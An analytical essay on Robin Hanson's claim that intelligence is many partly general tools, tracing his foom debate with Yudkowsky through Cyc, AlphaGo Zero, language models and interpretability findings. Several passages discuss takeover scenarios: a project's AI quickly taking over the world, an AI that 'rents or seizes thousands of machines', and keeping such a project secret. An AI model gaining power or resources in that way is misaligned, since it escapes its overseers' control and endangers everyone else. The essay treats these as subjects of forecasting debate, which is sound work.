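# Robin Hanson's view of intelligence as many small tools

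## The debate over whether one AI project could outrun the world

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, holds that intelligence is a large collection of tools. A tool, or module, is a component of a mind or program that helps with some mental tasks but not all. On this view, minds improve through many separate gains, and no single discovery provides them all. Since 2008 Hanson has used this view to argue against a local takeoff, or "foom", in which a single project's AI goes from minor importance to more power than the rest of the world within weeks or less. His main opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks such an event is likely.

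### The exchange, 2008 to 2014

Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, and argued there from June 2008, most intensely in November and December. Yudkowsky's institute later collected their posts, along with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller, in a free e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson began the November run with an imaginary company, UberTool, looking for investors. UberTool plans to develop a set of tools that help improve one another, to keep the improvements to itself, and to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could speed up the making of better computer tools and led a team on that plan for years. In 1968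 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and it dispersed without displacing much. Hanson explained the failure by arguing that a tool needs not only a few key insights but also thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky blamed weak feedback, because what the team produced did too little to improve the team itself. One failed team can't settle which of them is right, but their two explanations already contain most of the later argument.

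Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky defended, and Hanson opposed, the motion that the first movers in an "intelligence explosion" would soon control a larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. The term comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out that a machine smarter than its designers could design an even smarter one. The audience favored Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 after it, when many more people were undecided. Hanson gave the result little weight because, in his experience, contrarians usually win such debates.

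In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which is largely about how people might control a machine that had already pulled ahead of them. Hanson complained on Overcoming Bias that its 300 pages hardly touched his objection, and he asked readers what he was missing. He restated the objection in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that likens the scenario to the plot of a super-villain comic. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*.

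### What would count as a local takeoff

On 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky defined "fast" as "weeks or hours" rather than years or decades. He used "foom" to mean an AI far smarter than anything else around, able to quickly deliver technology that people would need decades to develop. His example was molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, which the AI might reach by ordering custom proteins over the internet.

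In Hanson's 2014 version of the scenario, one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a machine that a single person with ordinary tools can usually beat at first. Some weeks later, the machine can easily take over the world. In *The Age of Em* he allowed "days to months" and named two ways the system might gain on everybody else, which were getting better at stealing resources and getting better at innovation. Hanson's 2014 argument applies only to a project that starts small. It does not address one that already runs a tenth of the world's computers, though such a project might also end up dominant.

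Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how long a foom could last and still count as one. Ten days after giving his definition, Yudkowsky wrote that a two-year foom would still support his argument. A processor running at two billion steps a second completes about $10^{15}$ steps in a week and about $10^{19}$ in a century, so he saw no reason why a process on the machine's timescale should happen to take a week. But a slower takeoff depends more on secrecy. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

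They also disagreed about the amount of growth. Hanson reckoned that Yudkowsky's story required capability, measured as something like economic output, to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude (over 66 doublings) in roughly a week. Yudkowsky said that this was not his schedule. He imagined some years of work to bring the AI up to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth on the way to nanotechnology, and the rest only after that. So Hanson was partly objecting to a timetable Yudkowsky did not hold. His deeper complaint still applies, because on any timetable the project must at some stage improve faster than everyone else put together.

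### What they agreed on

Hanson takes the prospect of powerful AI seriously. On 18 November 2008 he listed the views he thought he and Eliezer Yudkowsky shared: that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that somebody should be working out how to make it friendly. In 2014 he added that he had always found it plausible that machines would eventually do pretty much all mental tasks better than people. Some of his allies were more sceptical. Econlib (2013), announcing the e-book, sided with him against a sudden foom but expressed surprise that he found superintelligence plausible at all.

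He also expects growth to become very fast. He counts about four abrupt jumps in growth so far: animal brains some 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. When he wrote in 2014, the world economy took about fifteen years to double. Extrapolating from the earlier jumps, he expected the next one to cut that to between a week and a month. At one doubling a month, output would grow some four-thousandfold in a year. He put the chance that the pattern would break down at between a quarter and a half.

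Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky remarked that most people who object to his scenario object to the word "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". Yudkowsky expects the gains to accumulate inside one system, while Hanson expects them to spread across an economy in which many teams sell to and copy one another. At Jane Street, someone asked Hanson about emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains, running twenty times faster than the originals. Hanson said that if no team could run them much more cheaply than its rivals, the whole economy would speed up and nobody would gain a local advantage.

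In November 2008 Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%. They disagreed less in practice than those figures suggest, since Hanson repeatedly said that someone should work on the possibility and that he was glad it was Yudkowsky. He worried that such a dramatic story would draw attention away from other scenarios.

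Recent arguments about AI often concern speed alone. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, says that "takeoff speed" classically meant the time between artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and suspects that it still explains much of the disagreement about how dangerous AI is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, recorded in November 2026 (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil gave around a 20% chance, and Daniel Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will yield AI more competent than any human expert. These estimates bear on Hanson's position only indirectly, because an explosion could be very fast and still take place in many companies at once.

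Hanson and Yudkowsky's different odds reflected a disagreement over what to trust. Hanson relied on concepts from research on economic growth because thousands of researchers had tested them on real cases. Yudkowsky answered that every past trend came from human brains running at a constant speed, so an AI that changes how it thinks would remove the cause that kept the trend steady. Technologists and economists still disagree. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes the two groups as far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground, and suggests that their disagreement may come more from their starting beliefs than from their beliefs about AI.

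### Architecture, content and recursive self-improvement

A small child can learn whatever language the family speaks. The brain design that makes this possible is an example of architecture, the overall design that organises a system's parts and determines how it learns. If the child learns French, that knowledge of French is content, the particular things a system knows and can do. In a computer program, people may enter content by hand or the program may learn it.

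At Jane Street, Hanson traced much of the dispute to how much weight each man gave to architecture and content. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and architecture mostly about deep insights. If so, a team that found the right insights could start a system that knew almost nothing and let it learn the rest. Hanson thought content mattered far more. He thought that people held a vast amount of it, that machines were far behind, and that a machine in a basement would stay behind unless it could somehow inherit what people already knew.

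Recursive self-improvement is the process by which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. Yudkowsky compared it to earning interest on a bond. Suppose a bond costs 100 dollars and pays 10 dollars a year. An owner who spends the interest has received 300 dollars after thirty years and still has the bond. An owner who puts every payment into more bonds at the same rate has about 1,745 dollars. The first owner's total interest grows linearly, $y = mt$. The second owner's holdings grow exponentially, $y = e^{mt}$, because their rate of growth depends on how much has already accumulated, $dy/dt = my$. Yudkowsky used these equations to show why one should expect a different kind of curve when AI contributes to its own improvement, though he did not think such equations could describe a real AI.

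For an AI, the loop might start when its programmers ask it to write a better procedure for storing its memories. Once it installs that procedure, all its work, including its next attempt at redesign, uses the better memory. Yudkowsky accepted that such loops can stall. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can rewrite its own code, gain perhaps 50% in speed, and then never improve again. He expected a self-improving AI either to stall in this way or to improve explosively, and thought there was very little room for anything in between.

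Yudkowsky reserved the term for an AI that rewrites its own thinking. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it much more widely, starting with cases where humans still do almost all the work. The choice of meaning affects the debate with Hanson because a system that rewrites itself keeps its gains unless somebody copies them. There is also a loop when an industry's AI products help engineers everywhere build the next generation, but that loop doesn't inherently favor a single winner.

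### Hanson's argument as three claims

Hanson has put his case in many ways over the years. It comes down to a chain of three claims.

1. Intelligence consists of many tools. Hanson defines it as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. A system that does well across a wide range of them probably needs thousands of good modules.
2. Progress therefore comes mostly in small steps. If thousands of modules each need work, no one advance can improve more than a modest part of the total. Hanson's word for the opposite condition is "lumpy": innovation is lumpy to the degree that its total value comes from a few large advances. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* he says that most innovation is lots of little things, with a few bigger ones once in a while.
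3. So no single project can pull far ahead. It would have to improve thousands of modules faster than the rest of the world, which is already trying as hard as it can. Better software does help people to write better software, but if it helps outsiders nearly as much as insiders, the project gains little ground.

His 2014 post on Overcoming Bias makes this argument with a story about a medieval blacksmith. Someone in the year 1000 hears that industry is coming, that it will be powerful, and that it involves iron and coal. They might imagine a smith who invents an industry, forges it at his own anvil, and then brandishes it in the town square while everybody bows. This is silly because industry sits in thousands of places, takes thousands of people to run, and needed thousands of inventions. Hanson thinks it is the same mistake to expect one project to build a superintelligence. In his view,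 "intelligence" is only a name for being better at many tasks, and there is no single place to improve it.

The story is a good one, but its force depends on the first claim. We know that industry is spread out, and the dispute is over whether intelligence resembles it. Yudkowsky said at Jane Street that intelligence seemed to him more like a car, a machine with a design and a function, and one workshop can build a car before the others do.

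Even if the first claim holds, the later ones may not follow. A mind might use thousands of tools but get most of them from a general learning method, a single procedure that can produce many different tools from data or practice. Finding that procedure would be one large step. Small steps can also add up to a big lead if one project takes many of them in private, each making the next one easier. Hanson responds to this last possibility by arguing that a project that keeps all its work private sells nothing, and so gives up the revenue it would need to grow.

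## Hanson's claim that intelligence is many partly general tools

Hanson defines intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. Like a decathlon score, this measures overall performance without explaining what produces it. The definition fits a machine with one excellent general-purpose mechanism as well as it fits a machine with ten thousand narrower ones, so the claim that intelligence is many tools needs separate arguments.

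Hanson stated the claim most fully in a 2014 post, *Irreducible Detail*. The key to being smart, he wrote, is having "many not-fully-general tools". Human brains contain many powerful modules and use many of them on each task. These modules often work well in our universe, though they would not in every possible one. Ordinary software gets smart in the same way. He still gave architecture a minor role. Each tool can have more than one use. A module for judging distances, for example, helps with throwing, driving and packing a suitcase, but not with grammar.

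### What the claim could be about

Take someone who speaks French, plays chess and keeps a company's accounts. Hanson's claim could be about any of three things:

1. What the finished mind contains. The French, the chess and the accounting may be separate tools with little in common.
2. The method that built those tools. One general learning method may have produced them all, or each may have needed its own kind of learning.
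3. The research that improves the method. A laboratory that wants a machine to learn as well as this person may need one discovery, or thousands of small fixes.

Natural selection is a simple process that works the same way everywhere, yet it has produced beetles and orchids whose details nobody could have worked out from the theory. A simple process could likewise produce a complicated mind. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post about whether general intelligence is feasible, guessed that the nearest thing to a general intelligence module might be a "skill acquisition module", which is not intelligent by itself but generates specialised modules. Even that module might be only partly general, because people seem to learn best what they can map onto ways of thinking they already have.

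Hanson makes this claim about what minds contain, the method by which they learn, and the research behind that method. In 2014 he wrote that to become much better at learning, a project would have to get better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. But most of his evidence is about what minds contain, while the dispute over foom depends more on the learning method and the research.

### Arguments from other fields

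*Irreducible Detail* argues by analogy with several well-studied fields where, Hanson observes, the best theories themselves limit what any future theory could easily predict. In thermodynamics, a system's entropy makes its precise state very hard to learn. In finance, knowing which asset will rise would be worth so much that few people can often know it. Codebreakers need to know many specific things about particular codes, because there are too many codes and ways to attack them for one method to break them all. The details of future innovations are hard to predict for much the same reason as asset prices. In an ecosystem, the species fit one another so closely that predicting one detail requires knowing many others.

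Hanson adds intelligence to this list. If most of its value comes from accumulating many expensive parts, there may be no powerful general theory to discover, and he calls this the main reason he doubts foom.

A reader objected in a comment on the post that the examples are of two types. Some systems have a fixed limit on how well anyone can predict them. Others, such as markets, adapt to each new theory until it stops working. Neither type is much like learning French, since French grammar doesn't change in response to being studied, and the thermodynamic limit applies as much to a mind made of many tools as to a mind with one mechanism. The ecosystem is a better comparison, but it supports both sides, because a simple general theory does explain how all that detail came about. That could be enough for someone building a mind, who would need a process that generates the detail but would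 not have to predict it.

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson compared intelligence to other kinds of tools. He said that most tools in industry, academia and education are specific, and that these specific tools provide most of the total value. He said the same of what people learn on the job and of what gives one company or nation an advantage over another. He argued that unless intelligence is unusual, most of what makes a mind intelligent should be little things too.

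However, people add all these tools to brains that already work. Pupils arrive at school able to learn, so the curriculum will consist mostly of specific things whether or not they share a powerful general learning method. It is also hard to tell how much general and specific tools each contribute. Reading is a fairly general tool, and a person who never learns to read will miss many of the specific tools as well. Hanson anticipated part of this objection, granting that someone could say researchers have found only small pieces so far because they have not yet reached the "mother lode".

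He then asked what reason anyone has to expect a mother lode. Intelligence could be simple if it had ten big pieces, but not if it had 100,000. Hanson suspects that people favor the small number because they think intelligence is best seen in top academics. They look at the mathematician John von Neumann and feel that he must have been better in five things, not 100,000. Hanson may be right about why people believe this, but that doesn't tell us how many pieces there are. The answer also depends on what one counts, since a learning method with ten parts could build a mind with 100,000.

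Hanson made the same point as a joke in "The Betterness Explosion", a post of 21 June 2011. In it, someone discovers a grand unified theory of betterness and uses it to make himself better, which helps him improve the theory, and soon he can take over the world. Hanson thinks we have little reason to expect such a theory, because "betterness" is mostly a concept about us and what we want, and he thinks much the same about a grand theory of intelligence. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, the podcaster Richard Hanania lists the post among Hanson's main pieces on the subject.

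A companion piece from February 2010, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, is about cities. Hanson's figures imply that the land in and around New York, equivalent to a square 52 miles on a side, made up more than a quarter of all land value in developed countries in 2002. Anyone with a deep theory of cities could build another New York elsewhere and make trillions of dollars. Hanson doesn't expect such a theory. He thinks cities and minds both work well mostly by getting many details right, and that the parts of each depend on one another too intricately for anyone to redesign the whole at once.

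The betterness joke works only if intelligence is as loose an idea as betterness. Better tea and better brakes have almost nothing in common, but many mental tasks involve predicting something from past observations, and prediction has a general theory. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. With enough data, it learns any pattern that a computer could generate. No computer can run this predictor exactly, and *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* noted in 2014 that attempts to approximate AIXI, an ideal agent based on it, had not had much success. A general theory of a large part of intelligence therefore already exists, so Hanson has to argue that no such theory gives a practical way to build a mind. The comparison with cities also has a weakness, because a programmer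 can test a thousand versions of a program but nobody can build a thousand trial cities.

Hanson gave Hanania another example in 2023. He said an ordinary corporation is a superintelligence of sorts because it is much more capable than any one person and can improve itself, though not very fast. A corporation does get high ability from many parts, but the parts are people, and most of them could learn many of the other jobs in the company. The example therefore depends on the general ability to learn that Hanson's opponents want him to explain.

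The parts also have to work together, which may give architecture a larger role than Hanson allows. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* illustrates this with imaginary minds scored out of 100 for social, spatial and scientific ability, where a mind's power is the product of its three scores. A social specialist with scores of 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500, and so does a spatial specialist with 5, 100 and 5. If the two are hard to connect, joining them might produce a mind with scores of 21, 21 and 5. Its power would be 2,205, less than that of either specialist. The numbers are invented, but they show how combining excellent modules could still produce a poor mind.

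### Whether a general factor counts against many tools

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, or g. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky cited g as "pretty weak" evidence that intelligence is not divided into lots of little pieces. To him, the mind looked more like a set of major systems working together, much as the body has one heart rather than a hundred small ones.

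Hanson replied a few days later that abilities might be correlated for other reasons. People choose partners of similar ability, being good at one task may help with another, and some overall resource in brain chemistry may vary from person to person. In 2014 he added that g would appear even if the quality of each module varied independently of the others.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that everyone has 1,000 modules, all equally variable and independent of one another, and that a person's score on a task is the sum of 500 modules. Each task uses its own random 500. Two tasks will then share about 250 modules, since half of those in the first task will also be in the second. If the variance of one module is $\sigma^2$, the covariance of the two scores is $250\sigma^2$ and the variance of each score is $500\sigma^2$, so the correlation is $250/500 = 0.5$. In general, with $N$ modules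 and $n$ in each task, the expected overlap is $n^2/N$ and the correlation is about

$$\rho = \frac{n^2/N}{n} = \frac{n}{N}.$$

With 100 modules per task, two tasks share about 10 and the correlation drops to 0.1. Across ten tasks, a single factor would account for 55% of the variance when the correlations are 0.5, and 19% when they are 0.1.

The idea is much older than the AI debate. Charles Spearman, who introduced the general factor, g, in 1904, thought it reflected something that all mental tests draw on. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson used dice to generate test scores with no general factor behind them and got the pattern that Spearman had taken as evidence for one. In his sampling theory, the mind has many small elements, each test samples some of them, and tests correlate because their samples overlap.

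Hanson's argument shows that g is compatible with many tools, but g doesn't support his view over the alternative. The correlation would also be 0.5 if half of the variance in every task came from one shared cause and the other half from causes specific to that task. The tools in Hanson's model would also have to be far from narrow, though still "not-fully-general", because when each task uses half of the modules, each module helps with half of all tasks.

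The larger problem for both men is that g measures differences between people. If everyone has the same general learning method, that method adds nothing to those differences, however important it is. Hanson made a similar point in 2011, when he wrote that there was little reason to think people with high IQs have a feature of brain architecture that others lack.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson went further and cited brain research as suggesting that many distinct modules contribute to each task. Muehlhauser reproduced the passage, and a reader complained that it made quick assertions that were much stronger than those in its sources. Muehlhauser agreed.

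### Chimpanzees and culture

Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the human species. In a 2013 technical report included in his book with Hanson, he notes that human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but argues that most of the difference between the two species is almost certainly in the brain's algorithms, the procedures it uses to think. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, had been enough to produce a human, it would probably have taken much less than five million years.

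Yudkowsky also thinks better algorithms made larger brains more worthwhile. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. An improved algorithm could have let our ancestors do the same thinking with a smaller brain and save some of that energy, but their brains grew. He concludes that a fairly short stretch of evolution, with no intelligent designer, found improvements that helped with an enormous range of tasks. People can program computers, though programming played no part in their ancestors' survival, and this is hard to explain if evolution had to perfect a separate tool for each task.

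Hanson answered in 2011 that the key human advantage was culture, which lets people accumulate what others have learned. Chimpanzees have some culture, but not enough. Humans had language, free hands and wider ranges, and culture may give only minor benefits until a species has enough of these supports. A small difference between brains could then lead to a huge difference between species. Yudkowsky had also pointed out that chimpanzees can't work as scientists in human society. Hanson replied that many people can't either, and that nobody concludes from this that their brains have a different architecture.

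Hanson described the mechanism to AI Impacts in 2019. Someone sits next to a person who is doing something, watches, and tries to do the same. This takes good observation, the ability to map another person's movements onto one's own, and fine control of the hands. Hanson thinks humans needed only modest improvements in each, and that brain research shows pretty much the same architecture in both species. He said evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence his view.

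Two experiments give his account some support. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but far better than either ape on social learning and communication. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave two groups of chimpanzees a puzzle box that released peanuts. To open it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold open a drawer and put the ball inside. None of the 66 chimpanzees worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one animal in each group, and 14 others learned the skill over the next two months. Chimpanzees can therefore learn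 from one another something they don't invent alone, which fits Hanson's view that humans and chimpanzees differ in how much culture they can support. But neither experiment shows how far an adult chimpanzee could get with as much culture to learn from as humans have.

Yudkowsky wrote that even if people could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's, the chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. He accepts that sharing knowledge greatly increased human power, and that some of the gain came from crossing a one-time threshold, but he thinks other such thresholds probably remain. For example, AIs might copy complete skills from one to another, which people cannot do.

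Hanson also concedes more than he seems to notice. He told AI Impacts that several unusual and independent changes were unlikely to have happened in a short time, so there was probably "one biggest thing", and that it had to do with culture. But watching and copying other people is a general learning method, or close to one, since it works for tying knots, cooking and speaking. If it set humans apart, human minds may hold many tools and still owe most of them to one broad ability. Hanson could reply that the ability is worth little to a learner with nobody to copy. This is a good reason to think content matters, but it doesn't show there are hundreds of separate kinds of learning.

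### The dispute over Cyc

Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to give a computer common sense by having people enter the knowledge by hand. He had earlier built Eurisko, a program that solved problems with rules of thumb and could revise those rules, including the ones it used for making revisions. Eurisko improved itself for a while and then stalled. Lenat concluded that researchers overrated architecture and that AIs learned slowly because they had so little knowledge. He planned to have people enter knowledge until the system had enough to ask questions, read and learn on its own.

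In November 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had since been wasting his life on Cyc. Hanson replied in a post, "I Heart Cyc", which he and Yudkowsky later reprinted. He argued that anyone who admired Eurisko that much should take seriously the lesson its creator drew from it. He called the size, scope and integration of Cyc's knowledge base "truly spectacular", though he thought it still held only a small fraction of common sense. He also predicted that if knowing a lot mattered anywhere near as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would try to import Cyc's knowledge.

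Yudkowsky thought that Cyc had almost no knowledge to import. He proposed testing a system by replacing every English name in it with a random string of symbols and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play exactly as before. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but it would know nothing about the real world, because its "Paris" was connected only to other words its programmers had typed in. Hanson answered that the test was unfair to any system whose job is conversation, since a person who heard and spoke random strings in place of words couldn't converse either. He suggested that answering encyclopedia questions might be the best weak ability to develop first, but said that nobody yet knew.

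By 2011 Hanson was less enthusiastic. He wrote that Cyc had a lot of content but still did not learn fast. He suggested that it might need more, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. These guesses are reasonable, but they would excuse almost any failure. If Cyc can fall short at any size without counting against the theory, its successes can't be much evidence for it.

Lenat worked on Cyc until his death in 2023. By then it held tens of millions of hand-entered statements and rules and had found some commercial uses, but it could not read and learn for itself. The language models that now answer encyclopedia questions learned from huge amounts of text, and their builders did not start by importing Cyc. Lenat and Hanson were right that a capable system would need a vast amount of content, but they backed the wrong way of getting it, and Yudkowsky was right that typing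 in statements would not produce a mind.

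## What deep learning shows about the claim

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself the board game Go. The original AlphaGo had first studied games between human experts, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a large number of adjustable weights. The network suggested moves and judged positions. A search procedure then explored likely continuations and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion, and training adjusted the weights so that the network would suggest the better move next time. After three days of playing against itself, the program played better than any human.

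In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero counted against Hanson's view. It played better than people without using any of the Go knowledge they had built up over centuries. If the need for accumulated human knowledge is what stops a new AI from racing ahead, it didn't stop this one. DeepMind also hadn't needed parts from a market of specialised suppliers. And in two years Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to being far beyond any human, without the self-improvement that had been most of Yudkowsky's case in 2008. He admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

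Hanson replied that he had never denied the existence of simple, powerful tools. Computers have long had superhuman ways to sort lists, and linear regression, an old statistical method, makes superhuman predictions on many tasks. AlphaGo Zero added one more such tool. He doubts that any small set of such tools would be enough for a system as broad as the world economy, because programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, whose details matter far more than their architecture. He had said of an earlier version of AlphaGo that a Go program has about the scope of an ordinary software product, whereas an AI with near-human ability at almost all economically important tasks would have a scope closer to a nation's.

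He also argued that one big advance should barely change what we expect from the next, just as a single large earthquake is weak evidence of how often large earthquakes happen. He acknowledged that two in a row would be stronger evidence. But the comparison works only if AlphaGo Zero was an isolated event. One reader of his reply counted it as the third or fourth in a series, because similar techniques had already transformed image recognition and produced programs that learned to play Atari games.

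Hanson's view about content is better supported. The rules of Go allow unlimited practice with a clear result at the end of every game, so the program could generate its own content. Few jobs allow this kind of practice. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II, where players see only part of the map, began by learning from recordings of human games.

### Language models and computing power

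Language models are a harder case for Hanson. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Companies then train it further on conversations and on tasks with checkable answers. The resulting network can translate French, write programs and explain tax rules, though nobody built a separate part for any of these. Hanson had expected that better learning would require progress on hundreds of specific kinds of learning, but one kind produced a wide range of abilities. Yudkowsky later wrote that generalising systems needed much less architectural complexity than he had expected, which put reality "way to the further Eliezer side of Eliezer".

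But Hanson was better at predicting what it would take to build such systems. In a July 2011 post in his book with Yudkowsky, he wrote that most AI successes come when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". He expected future superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". Neural networks were already an old method in 2011, and language models succeeded because of huge amounts of text and computing power. In the same passage, Hanson also credited recent successes to the integration of many small contributions, citing Watson, the IBM system that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson combined many separately built components, but today's models did not grow out of that design.

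In December 2008 Yudkowsky suspected that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer of the day, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so he thought the brain must compute very inefficiently and a good designer could do the same work with much less computing power. He called this a "very rough eyeball estimate" with no real numbers behind it. He still thought extra hardware could matter, and described an AI that improves slowly until it rents or seizes thousands of machines, then improves rapidly. But he thought a bad algorithm would gain little from the same hardware, and wrote that he would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon.

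Nobody has refuted the desktop estimate, because it concerns the best possible design, and people may be far from finding that. But it was badly wrong as a guide to what researchers would need in the following decades.

### A 2023 review of the predictions

In 2023 a contributor to the forum LessWrong reviewed the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky to see whose predictions had held up. To avoid picking out flattering or embarrassing remarks, the reviewer considered only predictions from the debate book about which strong evidence had since emerged. For each one, the reviewer asked whether events would have been more surprising to someone who believed Hanson or to someone who believed Yudkowsky.

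Five predictions seemed fairly clear. Yudkowsky did better on two, predicting that Cyc would not work and that AI would probably arrive before brain emulations. Hanson did better on the other three, about computing power, the sharing of knowledge between AI systems, and the sharing of improvements between them. The reviewer concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better", and thought that weighting the topics differently could give anything from a tie to a large win for Hanson.

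That verdict depends heavily on the finding about computing power. The reviewer dates the rise of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. Its builders used graphics processors, which let them train a much larger network in about a week than they otherwise could have. From then until 2020, the computing power used in leading machine-learning projects doubled about every six months. In 2023, even a frugal AI start-up would buy a machine more powerful than any supercomputer of 2008.

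Several commenters disagreed. One imagined sending either modern processors or modern research papers back to 2008. The commenter thought that researchers with only the papers would get pretty far on 2008 hardware, while researchers with only the processors might still have had to invent the methods. Another pointed out that learning takes a lot of computing power but running a finished model takes little, so a laptop can run a good one. The reviewer answered that the models that fit on a laptop were much worse than the best ones, and that a mind that can't keep learning lacks a big part of intelligence.

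The reviewer found other topics, closer to Hanson's claim about tools, too vague to score. Yudkowsky had told the researcher Richard Ngo that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist". He also recalled arguing in the debate that people design cars without a part of the brain for car design, but the reviewer searched the book for that argument and couldn't find it. The reviewer leaned towards Hanson on whether progress comes from a few insights or many small ones, citing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A commenter replied that the main difference was a lot more computing power, and expected somebody to match GPT-4 within two or three years using very simple code.

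I don't put much weight on the overall score. Two of Hanson's three wins are about sharing between AI systems, so they nearly count as one. None of the five clear predictions is about whether a mind consists of many tools.

### What researchers find inside networks

In 2017 Hanson wrote that the best guide to how much complexity a broad and capable system needs is the complexity people observe in such systems, and that artificial ones would provide more evidence once they existed. A reader who leaned towards his view said it would count against that view if long-run data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex.

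Researchers can now look inside language models, and much of their work concerns neurons. Each layer of a model contains thousands of these simple units. A neuron responds more strongly to some inputs than to others, and its response makes some next words more likely and others less likely.

Arithmetic is a good test because children learn a short general procedure for it at school. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models solve problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of one component with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, a model from Meta, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough to produce correct answers. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron, for example,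 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the chances of numbers in that range. Its combined effect with neurons that follow other rules makes 158 the most likely answer.

When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation, such as addition, mattered only for that operation, and the rest helped with at least one other. This is an excellent small example of many partly general tools, but one training process produced them all. Nikankin and colleagues also followed another model, Pythia-6.9B, through its training and saw the rules build up gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

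The study has limits. The researchers drew up the list of rules themselves, and these models read a number like 226 as a single token, which makes the school method harder to use. Current models can also write out their working or run a program to do the sum.

Until recently, most researchers thought neurons were usually too tangled to read one at a time, since a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. They therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts into learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's computation takes no more of the original neurons than of these features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main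 job and another 7% or so have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately.

On this account, many of a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs grew out of a single job. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata also trained an image-recognition network in a range of sizes, the largest 300 times the smallest. A small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for specific cars. As Hanson would expect, the larger networks used their extra capacity for more neurons with narrower jobs.

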